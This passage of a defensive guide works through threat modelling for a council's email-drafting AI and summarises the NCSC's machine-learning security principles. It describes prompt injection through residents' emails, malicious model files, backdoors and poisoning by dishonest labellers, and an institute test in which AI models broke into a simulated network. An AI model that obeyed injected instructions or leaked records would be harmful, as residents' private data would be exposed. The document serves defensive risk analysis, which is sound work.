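These terms only partly replace inspection, because the association may never find out if the supplier trains on tenants' letters despite the ban. A right to audit the supplier would help, but a housing association is unlikely to get one from a large AI company and may have to settle for an existing report by an independent auditor. Damages also can't make a leaked medical letter private again. For the most sensitive mail, the association should consider removing personal details before sending it to the supplier, or having a person sort it instead.

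## How is a threat model built, and how does it decide between models?

A threat model links each concern, such as malicious files, backdoors or careless suppliers, to a particular part of a particular design. The team can then compare designs and choose between models, which it couldn't do from a list of concerns alone. In principle 1.2, the NCSC asks developers to do this work, and government and industry guides describe the steps.

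Suppose a district council gets 40,000 emails a year from residents and wants software to help its staff answer them. It is considering three options:

- A: an open-weight language model that the council would download and run on its own server
- B: a hosted language model that the council would rent
- C: a small classifier that the council would train in-house, which sorts messages by department but cannot draft replies

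### The scope

The council's team picks one event, a leak of residents' records that would cost £2 million, and estimates how likely it is to happen within a year under each option. The prices and probabilities in this example are invented.

A narrow scope keeps the work manageable, which is why the Government Security Group advises separate workshops for different groups of components. But it also leaves out some risks. For example, Option C might send an urgent message to the wrong department. A comparison of leaks won't show that, so the council would have to study it separately.

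For a learned component, the scope must also include events before the purchase. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Microsoft's own engineers, treats the training data and the computers that store it as part of the system. The council can draw these for option C, but for A and B it can only draw a box for someone else's training and note what it doesn't know.

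### The diagram and the assets

Teams usually draw the system as a data flow diagram. Teaching material from Edinburgh Napier University lists the diagram's four elements: external entities (people and systems outside the one under study), processes, data stores and data flows. For threat modelling, the team also marks trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees.

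In the council's first design for A and B, a program puts each email into a prompt with instructions for drafting a reply. The model can search the council's records for details such as a tax balance. Replies to routine questions go out automatically, and an officer checks the rest. For C, a program passes each email to the classifier and moves it to the department the classifier picks.

| Point where trust changes | A | B | C |
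|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email enters the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model file arrives from outside | Yes | No | No |
| Emails and records go to a supplier | No | Yes | No |
| Staff collect old emails in one place for training | No | No | Yes |
| A stranger's text and residents' records meet in one prompt | Yes | Yes | No |

Many diagrams show the model as one box with one arrow going in, so it is easy to overlook that the prompt combines the email, the records and the council's own instructions. A language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, so a stranger's email can act as an instruction. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary. The council should therefore draw the three inputs as separate arrows.

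The team then lists the assets. The records and the passwords that open them come first, but residents' trust in the replies is also an asset. Microsoft warns that teams often give too little protection to abstract assets like trust and correctness. It also recommends writing down what the system must never do. The council might write that the model must never show one resident's records to another, and then test each design against that rule.

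### The attackers

An attacker profile covers what attackers want, what they can do and how much they will spend. The Government Digital Service (GDS) compares two of its own services in its guide to threat modelling. GOV.UK Pay, which takes payments, is likely to attract organised criminals, who may exploit unknown flaws or attack through a supplier. GOV.UK, the British government's main website, is more likely to attract state-backed groups and low-level hackers with political motives.

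The council might expect criminals who sell personal data, a dishonest contractor, and a resident who wants to read a neighbour's file. The resident may have no technical skill, but options A and B accept plain-English instructions from anyone with an email address. At the other extreme, No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* describes criminals who set up a fake hotel, with a lobby and working room service, to get at guests' computers through the Wi-Fi. The operation probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A council is unlikely to attract that much effort, though a supplier holding many councils' mail might.

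Attacker profiles written before 2026 probably underrate attackers with little skill. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its test of the two models on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

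These results don't show how likely a break-in at a real council is. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than intended. The NCSC warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Evidence from real attacks has also changed quickly. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of software fixes. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly than before. Their tools are noisy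 and so fairly easy to detect, although later ones may not be.

Option B would give these attackers a new target, the key that lets the council's program use the supplier's service. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes. It also considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, so the council should date each profile.

### STRIDE

The team can now look for threats at each part of the diagram. The best-known aid is STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) described for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) explains a version called "STRIDE per element", in which a team works through the list for each element of a data flow diagram. Microsoft used to ask its engineers to brainstorm, but found that some structure worked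 a lot better.

| Kind of threat | Meaning | Example at the council |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger forges a resident's address and asks about "my" account |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone swaps the model file in A |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An officer denies approving a reply, and there is no log |
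| Information disclosure | Exposing information to the wrong people | The supplier's staff read residents' emails in B |
| Denial of service | Making the service unavailable | Thousands of long emails tie up the server in A |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers the attacker should not have | Code in a model file takes over an engineer's account |

STRIDE works well for the ordinary software around a model but can miss attacks on the model itself. For example, a resident could hide instructions in an email that make the model disclose council records. This is information disclosure, but the resident hasn't forged an address, altered a file or broken into anything. A team that checks the permissions on each data flow would find nothing wrong with them, because the council invites the public to write in and has allowed the model to search the records.

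Marshall and colleagues explain that an attack through a model's inputs need not involve an access violation, yet they give elevation of privilege as its closest traditional parallel. GDS advises people not to worry about putting threats in the right category, since the aim is to think of them and write them down. That is sensible, but the six headings do little to help people think of prompt injection.

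Kohnfelder and Garg also discuss trust abuse, a threat that matters for option B but falls outside the six headings. Their example is software from a trusted company that sends a user's profile back to the company without asking. A supplier that trained its model on residents' emails against the council's wishes would be doing much the same.

Copying someone else's finished threat model can also mislead. The Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model* lists 14 threats to a fictional grants service that uses no machine learning. One threat is that a cloud supplier's staff could copy the data, and the remedy is to encrypt it with a key that the customer holds. This wouldn't work for an ordinary hosted model, which has to process an email unencrypted to answer it. Marshall and colleagues suggest homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted,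 but they noted in 2019 that Microsoft was investing little in it.

A threat model can also list too many threats. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* reports that Microsoft's free threat modelling tool produced 96 threats from a diagram of a small machine-learning system, and that engineers commonly complain about how long such lists take to review.

### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a tree with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, each broken down further. Some branches are alternatives, of which the attacker needs only one, and others are steps that are all required. If each step has a price, a set of alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one, and a set of required steps costs their sum.

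A small tree for option A, with the goal of copying many residents' records, might have four alternatives:

- hide code in a model file and get the council's engineer to load it (£5,000)
- trick the model by email (£500), which requires both
  - finding wording that the model obeys (£300)
  - finding out how to make it search other people's records (£200)
- bribe an officer who has access (£20,000)
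- break into the council's network (£30,000)

The cheapest attack costs £500. The team can work out on paper how defences would change that. If the model could see only the sender's own record, the attacker would also need a flaw in the program that selects records, which might cost £25,000 to find. The malicious file would then be the cheapest route, at £5,000. If the council also limited itself to weights-only files from a known publisher, bribery might be the cheapest, at £20,000.

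Prices depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* points out that someone with the skills to do the work alone may care more about time than money, and recommends separate estimates for different types of attacker. Prices also change over time. A team might have guessed £30,000 for the network break-in in 2025, but the AI Security Institute's test suggests it could soon cost a few hundred pounds on a poorly monitored network. The council would then gain more from improving its general security than from debating models further.

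Attack trees have their own weaknesses with learned components. A team can research the price of a lock pick, but it can't know the cost of finding an input that fools a particular model until someone tries. Attacks can also rarely be labelled simply "possible" or "impossible", because one that usually fails may still succeed if the attacker sends enough emails. A tree also contains only the routes that somebody thought of, so Schneier suggests passing it to another person to add more, over several months if necessary.

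### Microsoft's questions for machine learning

Marshall and colleagues try to fill these gaps with questions for a security review. They want security engineers and data scientists to be able to talk to each other without either having to learn the other's job. Several of their questions would be useful to the council:

- If someone tampered with the training data, how would you know?
- If the model's answers were wrong but caused no error messages, how would you know?
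- Does the model return raw confidence scores that someone could record and copy?
- Are you using pre-built models from third parties, and how do you check that you can trust them?

The guide tells teams to assume that both the training data and its provider are compromised. This is a helpful starting point for options A and B, where the council can't inspect the data or the provider. To address backdoors, the guide recommends, among other measures, training all sensitive models in-house, which favours option C.

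Many of the questions are written for readers who train the model or sell access to it. A buyer has to send most of the questions about training data to the supplier. The guide is also from 2019, before organisations commonly used language models to read mail. Its closest match to prompt injection is "neural net reprogramming", in which a specially crafted query makes a model do a task its creator didn't intend. The guide suggests disabling the offender's account, but the council can't do that to a member of the public, who needs no account to send an email.

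Microsoft's newer *Complete AI threat modeling* deals with prompt injection directly, recommending that teams keep instructions separate from data and give the model only the access it needs. The drawbacks include a more complicated system, slower responses and staff time spent approving actions. The advice is more useful for identifying weak designs than for choosing between models, because a team could apply it to both A and B and still not know which to pick.

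### Rating the threats

Scoring threats is a quick way to rank them. GDS rates the attacker's reward and the difficulty of the attack from 0 to 5 each, then subtracts the difficulty from the reward. The council might give prompt injection a reward of 4 and a difficulty of 1, for a score of 3, and a supplier breach a reward of 5 and a difficulty of 4, for a score of 1. Prompt injection therefore deserves attention first. But the scores can't be meaningfully added up, so they don't show whether A's threats together are worse than B's.

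The team can make that comparison with probabilities. Suppose it guesses the chance that each route leads to the £2 million leak in a given year, and treats the routes as independent, meaning that whether one route succeeds doesn't change the chance that another does.

| Route to the leak | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model file | 0.02 | – | – |
| Backdoor | 0.005 | – | – |
| Supplier breach | – | 0.03 | – |
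| Prompt injection | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Theft of the collected training emails | – | – | 0.005 |
| Chance of a leak | 12.2% | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss per year | £245,000 | £254,000 | £10,000 |

The chance that a route fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them fail is the product of these numbers. The chance of a leak by at least one route is therefore

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means "multiply together for every route". For A, this is 1 − (0.98 × 0.995 × 0.90) = 0.122. For B, it is 1 − (0.97 × 0.90) = 0.127.

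The routes may not be independent, since a criminal who fails with a malicious file may try prompt injection next. This makes little difference here, because the total can't be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum of them all, regardless of how the routes are related. That puts A between 10% and 12.5%, and B between 10% and 13%.

The team has also left out routes that are equally likely under every option, such as a break-in through the council's ordinary network. Including them would raise all three totals but leave the order unchanged. But option A requires adding a server, and if that made a break-in more likely, the difference would belong in the table.

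### Changing the design

Prompt injection accounts for most of the risk in both A and B, so the team looks at it more closely. The team might have reached 0.10 by multiplying three guesses: a 50% chance that someone makes a serious attempt during the year, a 40% chance that the model follows the injected instructions, and a 50% chance that many records then leak.

The council could reduce the last of these by having an ordinary program match each email to the sender's own case and give the model only that record, with no ability to search for others. A bulk leak would then also require a fault in the matching program. If that cut the last guess from 50% to 5%, the chance of a leak through prompt injection would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01.

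| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First design | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Model sees only the sender's record | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Reduction in expected loss per year | £176,000 | £175,000 |

Switching from B to A in the first design would save only about £9,000 a year, so the change in design matters far more than the choice between A and B. Schneier reached a similar conclusion about PGP, a program for encrypting email. People argued about the length of its encryption keys, even though an attacker could much more easily record what the user typed.

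Even after the change, a hidden instruction could make the model write something rude or false to the sender, and someone who forged a resident's address could ask about that resident's account. These harms are much smaller than a £2 million leak, but the council should still have an officer check replies that contain personal details.

The team also has to choose a response to each remaining threat. For the malicious file in A, it could accept only safetensors files from a known publisher. If this cut the risk from that route from 2% to 0.1%, A's total would fall from 3.5% to 1.6%. The council can't do much about a breach at B's supplier beyond sending less information and monitoring. GDS lists monitoring as a response because early detection can limit the damage. The Department for Education's guide, also called *Performing threat modelling*, includes stopping a high-risk activity, which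 here would mean not using a model to draft replies.

### When the ranking changes

Option C has the lowest risk in every version, but it saves the staff less work. Whether drafting is worth the extra risk depends on how much time it saves. With the narrower access to records but no change to the file format, A's expected loss is £69,000 a year, about £59,000 more than C's. If staff time costs £25 an hour, drafting has to save about three and a half minutes per email to cover the difference. With the safer file format as well, it has to save only about one minute and twenty seconds. In the first design, it would have had to save 14 minutes. These figures ignore the cost of the software, which could easily change which option is better.

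They also treat a 1.6% chance of losing £2 million as equivalent to losing £32,000 every year. A council that couldn't absorb a £2 million loss might reasonably prefer C even if drafting saved more time than that.

The order of A and B depends on small differences. Prompt injection is equally likely in both, so it doesn't affect their order. With the original guesses, A is safer only if the chance of a supplier breach is above about 2.5%, and the team guessed 3%. B would become safer if the chance of a malicious file rose from 2% to just over 2.5%, or the chance of a backdoor from 0.5% to just over 1%. But the table assumes that B's model has no backdoor, and giving it the same 0.5% chance as A's would raise B's total in the first design to 13.1%.

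The guesses are far too rough to settle a difference this small. The council could reasonably treat A and B as equal on this risk and choose on other grounds, such as whether it has someone who can maintain a server. The safetensors requirement makes the difference more convincing. With that requirement and the narrower access, B is safer only if the chance of a supplier breach is below about 0.6%.

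The case for changing the design is much stronger. In the first design, switching from B to A would do more good than narrowing access only if the chance of a supplier breach were above 11%, nearly four times the team's guess. Narrowing access would do as much good as the switch even if it cut the chance of prompt injection only from 10% to 9.5%.

### Are invented probabilities worth using?

An obvious objection is that these probabilities have no empirical basis. Nobody has counted how many councils leaked records through a drafting model last year, so a figure like 12.2% looks far more precise than it is. A team could also adjust its guesses until they favoured the model it already wanted. *Cyber threat*, which draws on interviews with 16 senior practitioners, found that most organisations still rely on qualitative ratings, though some also use numbers.

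Ratings in words still involve guesswork, however. If the council rated both A and B "medium", it couldn't work out how wrong that guess could be before the decision changed. According to JD Supra's *UK NCSC revises risk management guidance*, the NCSC's 2023 guidance offers a toolbox that includes both qualitative and quantitative information, and encourages people to choose whatever suits the problem.

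The council needs to know whether any plausible chance of prompt injection would make the narrower access a bad idea, not whether the chance is exactly 10%. If the chance were 2%, cutting it to 0.2% would still save about £35,000 a year, which would probably pay for a few weeks of programming. If it were 0.1%, the saving would be less than £2,000, and the work might not be worthwhile. The council therefore only has to decide whether the chance is above or below the threshold at which the work becomes worthwhile, which is often easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

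The team can also check some guesses against evidence. In the scan of Hugging Face models earlier in 2026, about one upload in 2,600 was malicious, so an engineer who loaded one at random would have about a 0.04% chance of getting a malicious file. To reach the team's 2%, the engineer would have to load about 50 random uploads in a year, and every malicious file would have to lead to the full leak. The guess looks too high for a careful team, but it could be too low if an attacker targeted the council.

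Microsoft has a different objection, to multiplying impact by likelihood. It argues that an event that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a service used worldwide, so a low likelihood is falsely reassuring. It recommends using impact to decide which threats come first, and likelihood to decide how to respond. For the council, a failure that happened once in a million emails would have about a 4% chance of occurring in a year. Using a yearly probability avoids the mistake Microsoft describes, because it already accounts for the number of emails. Still, Microsoft is right that severe threats deserve a plan even when the product is small.

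The calculation gives a probability of zero to any route that nobody listed. The Government Security Group recommends getting feedback from people who weren't in the workshops, and these people may well notice missing routes. To guard against people adjusting their guesses, the council could have each person write down their probabilities separately before anyone calculates the totals.

### Dependence on one supplier

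The 3% for a supplier breach doesn't show how many other organisations would be affected on the same day. In *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, Leytes (2026) simulated a banking system in which 220 banks used 60 AI suppliers, and the largest supplier served 194 of the banks. Compromising a supplier in the most critical group caused, on average, about 8.3 times the loss of compromising one in the middle group, though its criticality score was only about 3.1 times as high. Losses grew disproportionately because affected banks passed them on to one another. The simulation illustrates how a shared supplier could spread harm, but it gives no evidence of how likely that is, because the data are synthetic and the concentration was built in. Leytes warns against reading any of the results as a forecast.

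A similar problem could arise among councils, even though they don't owe each other money as banks do. Suppose ten neighbouring councils each face a 3% yearly chance of a supplier breach. If they all use different suppliers, and the breaches are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one council has a leak but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share a supplier, and a breach exposes all its customers, there is a 3% chance that all ten have a leak at once. The expected number of leaks is the same in both cases. But if all ten have a leak at once, they can't lend each other staff, and the supplier has to help all of them.

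A supplier with many customers also gets a higher reward score in the GDS scoring, because an attacker can get every customer's data from one break-in. But it may have better defences than a small company, which raises the difficulty of an attack, so the council can't assume that a large supplier is either safer or more dangerous.

Renting from two suppliers would protect the council if one of them failed or withdrew its model. But if both received residents' emails, the chance of at least one breach would rise from 3% to 5.9%. The council could instead keep a second supplier on standby and send it no mail until the first failed. Staff should also practise answering email without the model, since a fault could affect both suppliers.

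Option A involves less of this dependence, but the council may have to find a replacement itself when someone discovers a flaw in the model.

### What would reopen the decision

The finished threat model should record the choice, the guesses behind it and the changes that would make the team look again. Otherwise, a later team may not realise that the council chose A on the condition that it couldn't search the records. If the council adopts A with both protections, its record might include these changes:

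| Change | Guess it affects | Why the team should look again |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives the model wider access to records | Prompt injection, 1% | The chance could return to 10% |
| The publisher releases a new version | Malicious file, 0.1%; backdoor, 0.5% | The earlier checks covered a different file |
| Cheap AI tools get better at breaking into networks | Break-in, left out as common to all options | General security may need the money more |
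| Drafting saves less than one minute and twenty seconds per email | Value of drafting | C may be the better choice |
| A hosted supplier offers strong evidence of a breach risk below 0.6% | Supplier breach, 3% | B may be safer than A |

The team can already expect one of these changes. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thinks open models will probably match, during 2027, the hacking ability shown in the AI Security Institute's test. Attackers could then run such a model themselves, without a supplier's safeguards.

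The council should also set a date for a review, even if nothing on the list seems to have happened by then. The UK Health Security Agency requires its teams to repeat threat modelling at least once a year, after a security incident, and when they connect a new external service. GDS suggests a shorter review every two months and finds that 90 minutes is usually enough. If the council had held a yearly review in September 2026, just before the NCSC observed the rise in AI-assisted attacks, it would not have reconsidered its guesses until the following September. With a review every two months, it would have noticed the rise by the end of November.

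## What do the NCSC principles ask of developers?

The district council's threat model covers one of the fifteen principles in the NCSC's May 2024 edition. The other fourteen range from staff training to the destruction of old models. The principles are for anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system with a machine-learning component, so they also apply to an organisation that only rents a model.

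For each principle, the NCSC gives goals, reasons and suggested actions. It wrote the principles for a generic project and left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Choosing a model is principle 2.4, the eighth in the list, after securing the supply chain and the development computers. That order suits a developer who has already decided what to build. A buyer would do better to read 2.4 alongside 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1, because all four affect which model to adopt.

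### Design (1.1 to 1.4)

Principle 1.1 is about awareness: security should be part of the project at every stage, and the people who build models should know how models fail. The NCSC points to research showing that many practitioners don't know the weaknesses of the methods they use, or have no tools to look for them. It is also concerned about people who train models with "low code" tools and don't think of themselves as developers. It recommends training on evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and regular security reviews throughout the project. At the housing association, both the engineer and the clerk who labels the emails should have this training.

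Principle 1.2, on threat modelling, asks developers to understand how the model should perform, what an attack on it would do to the rest of the system, and how to detect and correct a failure. The NCSC reasons that new attacks keep appearing and existing defences have serious limits, so the owner has to plan for the model to fail. Developers should write a high-level threat model that considers confidentiality, integrity and availability, then work through some ways the model could fail.

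One of these failures is a sudden jump in the error rate. The cause could be an attack, inputs unlike the training data, or drift (a gradual change in the inputs). The NCSC asks how the owner would notice the jump, and warns that the model can't detect it itself. The email sorter, for example, could wrongly give a false invoice a score of 0.97 for the invoices folder.

The NCSC doesn't suggest a method, but a simple one would work for the association. Suppose the sorter normally misfiles 2% of messages. Each day, someone checks 50 messages picked at random and raises the alarm if four or more are in the wrong folder. At the normal error rate, this would cause a false alarm about once every eleven working weeks. If the rate jumped to 10%, the check would have a 75% chance of raising the alarm on the first day and 94% within two days. A rise to 4% would be harder to spot, with only about an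 even chance of an alarm in a working week.

This check would almost certainly miss one false invoice among 600 messages, because a single error hardly changes the error rate. The association still has to match invoices against orders.

The NCSC also asks what would happen if the model stopped working as intended. Sorting 600 messages by hand at ten seconds each takes 100 minutes, so the association could switch the sorter off for a day. An organisation that had cut its staff after adopting a model might not have that option.

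The NCSC suggests putting controls outside the model, such as if-then rules, to limit the damage from a failure. It also wants developers to document the model's inputs, outputs and limits, so that people working on other parts of the system don't expect too much of it.

Under principle 1.3, developers should understand how published information could help an attacker. Attackers often start with reconnaissance, and a company that announces which open model it has fine-tuned makes a transfer attack easier. The NCSC wants organisations to review material, including marketing, privacy policies, academic papers and open-source code, before releasing it. The reviewers should come from several backgrounds, and non-technical staff should know what needs review.

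Principle 1.4 covers the weaknesses specific to the proposed system. Developers should know the possible defences, build them into the design, and use what they learn to update the threat model. Finding a weakness during design avoids the disruption of fixing a live system. Which weaknesses matter depends on the data, its sensitivity, where the system runs and what would happen if it failed. The NCSC's example is a chat assistant that accepts anything a user types, which an attacker could use to reach private data. Filtering the input and limiting what the model can access would be safer.

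Martin R describes a real case in which MathGPT turned plain-English questions into code for doing mathematics. A security researcher realised that the system ran users' text as code, used this to get into the computer that hosted it, and extracted a secret key before reporting the problem.

The NCSC recommends red teaming, in which people play the part of an attacker. An organisation that can't afford a full exercise can still think like an attacker whenever it makes an important design decision. It should also run automated tests and hold a formal security review before release.

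A team can do most of the work for principle 1.2 before it has any model in mind, but it needs candidate models for much of 1.4. The association could shortlist two models, then have the engineer and the finance clerk spend an afternoon trying to get false invoices past each one. If 15 of 40 wordings got past the first model and only three of the same 40 got past the second, the association would have a good reason to prefer the second. That model still wouldn't be safe, since a fraudster needs only one wording that works.

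### Development (2.1 to 2.4)

The goals of principle 2.1 are to understand the supply chain well enough to trust it, and to recognise the influence of data, labels and insiders. The NCSC's reasons include poisoned datasets, disguised models on public hubs and malicious model files. It also points to research on compilers, which convert a trained model into a form that runs efficiently on particular hardware. An attacker can add a backdoor during this step, after the checks on data and training are finished, so a buyer should test the compiled model it will run.

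The NCSC wants developers to hold suppliers of models and data to the same standards as suppliers of other software. It recommends a bill of materials to identify outside components. It advises developers to use untrusted data only as a last resort, because researchers have tested the methods for finding poisoned examples mainly in academic settings. Alternatives include synthetic data and techniques for learning from small datasets, but these also have problems. For instance, generating synthetic examples can amplify patterns in the original data.

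To guard against dishonest labellers, the NCSC suggests vetting labellers according to the harm they could do or, where vetting isn't feasible, splitting the dataset so that nobody labels all of it. Splitting may help less than it seems to, because in fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. A contractor who labels only 1,000 of the association's 5,000 emails could still poison 100 of them.

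In the 2022 edition, the NCSC also suggested having several people label each item and auditing labels at random. These checks would work well against the dishonest contractor, who labelled 100 invented emails as invoices whatever they contained. If a colleague relabelled a random tenth of the emails, the chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones would be about 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 38,000. Roughly ten would turn up, and the colleague would disagree with most of their labels. But a careful attacker could hide the trigger in emails that look like invoices, and the colleague would then choose the same label.

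Principle 2.2 covers the computers and software that developers use to build the model. The goal is for developers to treat datasets and models as valuable assets and to know where they are, who can use them and what effect their loss would have. An attack at this stage can affect the system for the rest of its life, and weaknesses from an informal research environment can be hard to remove later. The NCSC recommends ordinary security measures such as prompt software updates, multi-factor authentication, limited access, encryption and logging. It also tells developers to watch for newly published flaws in the software they rely on.

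Martin R gives two examples of why this matters. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a PyTorch component to the main public index of Python packages. Installation tools normally took the public version first, so many users got the malicious one without realising. In March 2023, researchers found a flaw in MLflow, a tool for tracking models, that let a remote attacker read any file on the computer running it. The developers fixed the flaw quickly, but users were safe only after they updated. The NCSC recommends MLflow elsewhere in the principles, which shows that tools that support security also need maintenance.

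Principle 2.3 is about keeping records of models and datasets throughout their lives. The main goal is to be able to return to a version known to be good. Datasets change often for legitimate reasons, and without records it is difficult to pick out a malicious change. The NCSC recommends version control, which shows who changed what and when, and lets a team review changes beforehand. For each model, the records should include:

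- the dataset used in training
- the creator or a contact
- the intended use and known limits
- a hash or digital signature
- how long to keep the data, and how to destroy the model

If the association buys a model, the supplier has to provide most of this. The NCSC also wants every model to have an owner who is responsible for its security, ideally someone who helped create it. Nobody at the association will have done that for a bought model, so the manager of the email service may be the best choice.

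Principle 2.4 bears most directly on adoption. The model should suit the task and be no more complex than necessary, and the developer should know its weaknesses. Much of the NCSC's reasoning concerns capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern the model can learn, which depends on its architecture and number of weights. A model with too little capacity performs poorly. One with too much for its training data may perform well, but it is more likely to memorise the data, gives an attacker room to hide malware, and can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

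The NCSC's main advice is to try several types of model, starting with simple ones that people can interpret. Developers should choose a neural network because the requirements call for it, not by default. Interpretable models make it easier to spot odd behaviour, predict how the model will handle unfamiliar inputs, and see where it needs rules around it. In the linear version of the sorter, for example, an engineer can see that "order number" adds 1.6 to the score for invoices, so any stranger can raise that score by typing those words.

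The NCSC gives some rough rules for how much data a model needs. It suggests 1,000 images per class for image recognition and ten examples "per prediction" for regression, although people usually state the regression rule as ten per input variable. Under the usual version, the association's 5,000 emails would support a simple model that uses about 500 phrases. For classification, the NCSC recommends a learning curve, in which the developer trains the model on increasing amounts of data and checks its accuracy. If accuracy rises from 88% to 92% when the number of emails doubles, but only to 92.5% when it doubles again, more labelling probably isn't worth the effort. None of these rules helps much in deciding whether to adopt a large language model that someone else has trained.

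Pre-trained and hosted models save money and technical work, but attackers may already have designed attacks against the base model. The NCSC tells developers to weigh this risk before choosing such a model.

Developers who need a neural network can also consider pruning, which removes unneeded weights after training. The NCSC warns that pruning can make a model perform worse and that most of the evidence on it is academic. Pruning changes the file, so the publisher's signature no longer covers it. A buyer should check the signature before pruning, then hash and test the pruned model.

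### Deployment (3.1 and 3.2)

The goal of principle 3.1 is to give users helpful answers without details an attacker could use. Exact scores make it easier to copy a model or find an input that fools it, so the NCSC wants each type of user to see only what they need. At the association, a clerk might see the folder, while an engineer can also see the four scores. Users who need more detail but aren't fully trusted could get a chart or rounded numbers. The default settings should be secure.

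These limits make attacks harder but don't prevent them, since some attacks need only the model's final answer. The NCSC also explained in 2022 how other parts of a system can leak information. For example, if a website resizes every picture before sending it to the model, an attacker can work out the model's input size.

Principle 3.2 is about monitoring. The owner should know what normal inputs look like, recognise unusual ones, and keep logs good enough to investigate an attack discovered much later. Many attacks involve repeated queries, often sent much faster than an ordinary user's. The NCSC suggests automated monitoring, limits on how quickly someone can send queries, and human review of suspicious behaviour.

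A per-user limit is easy to evade when anyone can create an email address. If the association flagged any address that sent more than 20 messages a day, a fraudster with 50 addresses could still send 1,000 a day without being flagged. The association should also monitor the total, because an extra 1,000 messages would stand out if it normally gets a few hundred a day. The logs would contain tenants' letters, so they need the same protection as the mailbox.

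### Operation (4.1 to 4.3)

Principle 4.1 covers continual learning, in which a model keeps changing after release. The NCSC wants developers to decide whether they need it, understand how attackers could exploit it, and be able to find and correct harmful updates. The NCSC's definition includes any case where data collected during operation affects the model's behaviour. Taken literally, this includes a language model that looks up old emails before it answers, even though its weights never change.

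Continual learning can improve security because the model adapts to new conditions and is harder to attack while it keeps changing. But it also lets untrusted people influence the model. Suppose the association retrains the sorter every week and treats any message that staff leave where the sorter put it as correctly filed. A fraudster could send harmless price lists that contain an unusual phrase and land in the invoices folder. If the finance clerk ignores them, the sorter gradually learns to associate the phrase with invoices.

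Retraining can also make a model forget things it used to do correctly. For both reasons, the NCSC says developers should treat a retrained model as a new one. They can run it alongside the current version in a closed test environment, or try it with a small group of users first. If an important measurement changes by more than a set amount, a person should investigate before release. The team should also keep the old version in case it needs to restore it.

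These checks are good at finding broad damage, but they could easily miss the fraudster's phrase because the test messages probably wouldn't contain it. The association could avoid most of the problem by retraining only on messages that someone has checked.

Under principle 4.2, developers should process inputs in ways that help the model work securely, and protect sensitive data. Many attacks depend on a precisely made input, so a small change to that input can make the attack fail. For example, saving an image as a compressed JPEG sometimes removes the tiny alterations that would have fooled a model. The NCSC recommends filtering unwanted content and reviewing the filters regularly in case attackers find a way past them.

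It also recommends checking for inputs that are unlike the training data. One method is to check the model's highest score. The association's code already does this, sending any message with a top score below 0.8 to a person. Another method is temperature scaling, which can correct a model that is too confident. Many models turn raw scores into probabilities by calculating e^(z/T) for each raw score z and dividing each result by their total. The temperature, T, is normally 1. If the raw scores for four folders are 6, 3, 2 and 1, the top probability is 93%. Raising T to 2 lowers this to 69%, so the message goes to a person. The developer chooses T by comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right. Neither method is reliable against an attacker who has found an input that gets a very high score.

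To protect personal data, the NCSC suggests techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no individual's record makes much difference to the result. Some of its other suggestions are weaker than they may look. It lists hashing as a way to make data unreadable, but an ordinary computer can hash all of the roughly one billion possible British mobile numbers to find a match. It also describes pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, as a way to anonymise data, but under British data protection law the information is still personal data for an organisation that can link the codes back to people.

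The goal of principle 4.3 is that anyone who finds a weakness can report it, and that organisations share what they learn from incidents. The NCSC says sharing is especially useful because machine learning changes quickly and is becoming part of critical systems. It wants organisations to publish a clear process for reports, tell the relevant authorities about incidents, and consider writing up attacks for MITRE's ATLAS. It also wants them to give security researchers consent to report and publish what they find.

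Flaws in a model can take longer to fix than to report. If a tenant discovers a phrase that sends any message to the invoices folder, the association can add a rule that day to block the phrase. Fixing the flaw itself would require retraining the model, which only the supplier could do if the model is hosted. The association should therefore know in advance how to pass reports on to the supplier.

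### End of life (5.1 and 5.2)

Principle 5.1 asks organisations to retire models and their data securely. Attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, so discarding one carelessly can expose the people in that data. The NCSC advises planning a model's lifespan and disposal early, then checking at the end of its life whether the plan is still appropriate. This is especially important for models on devices outside the organisation's control.

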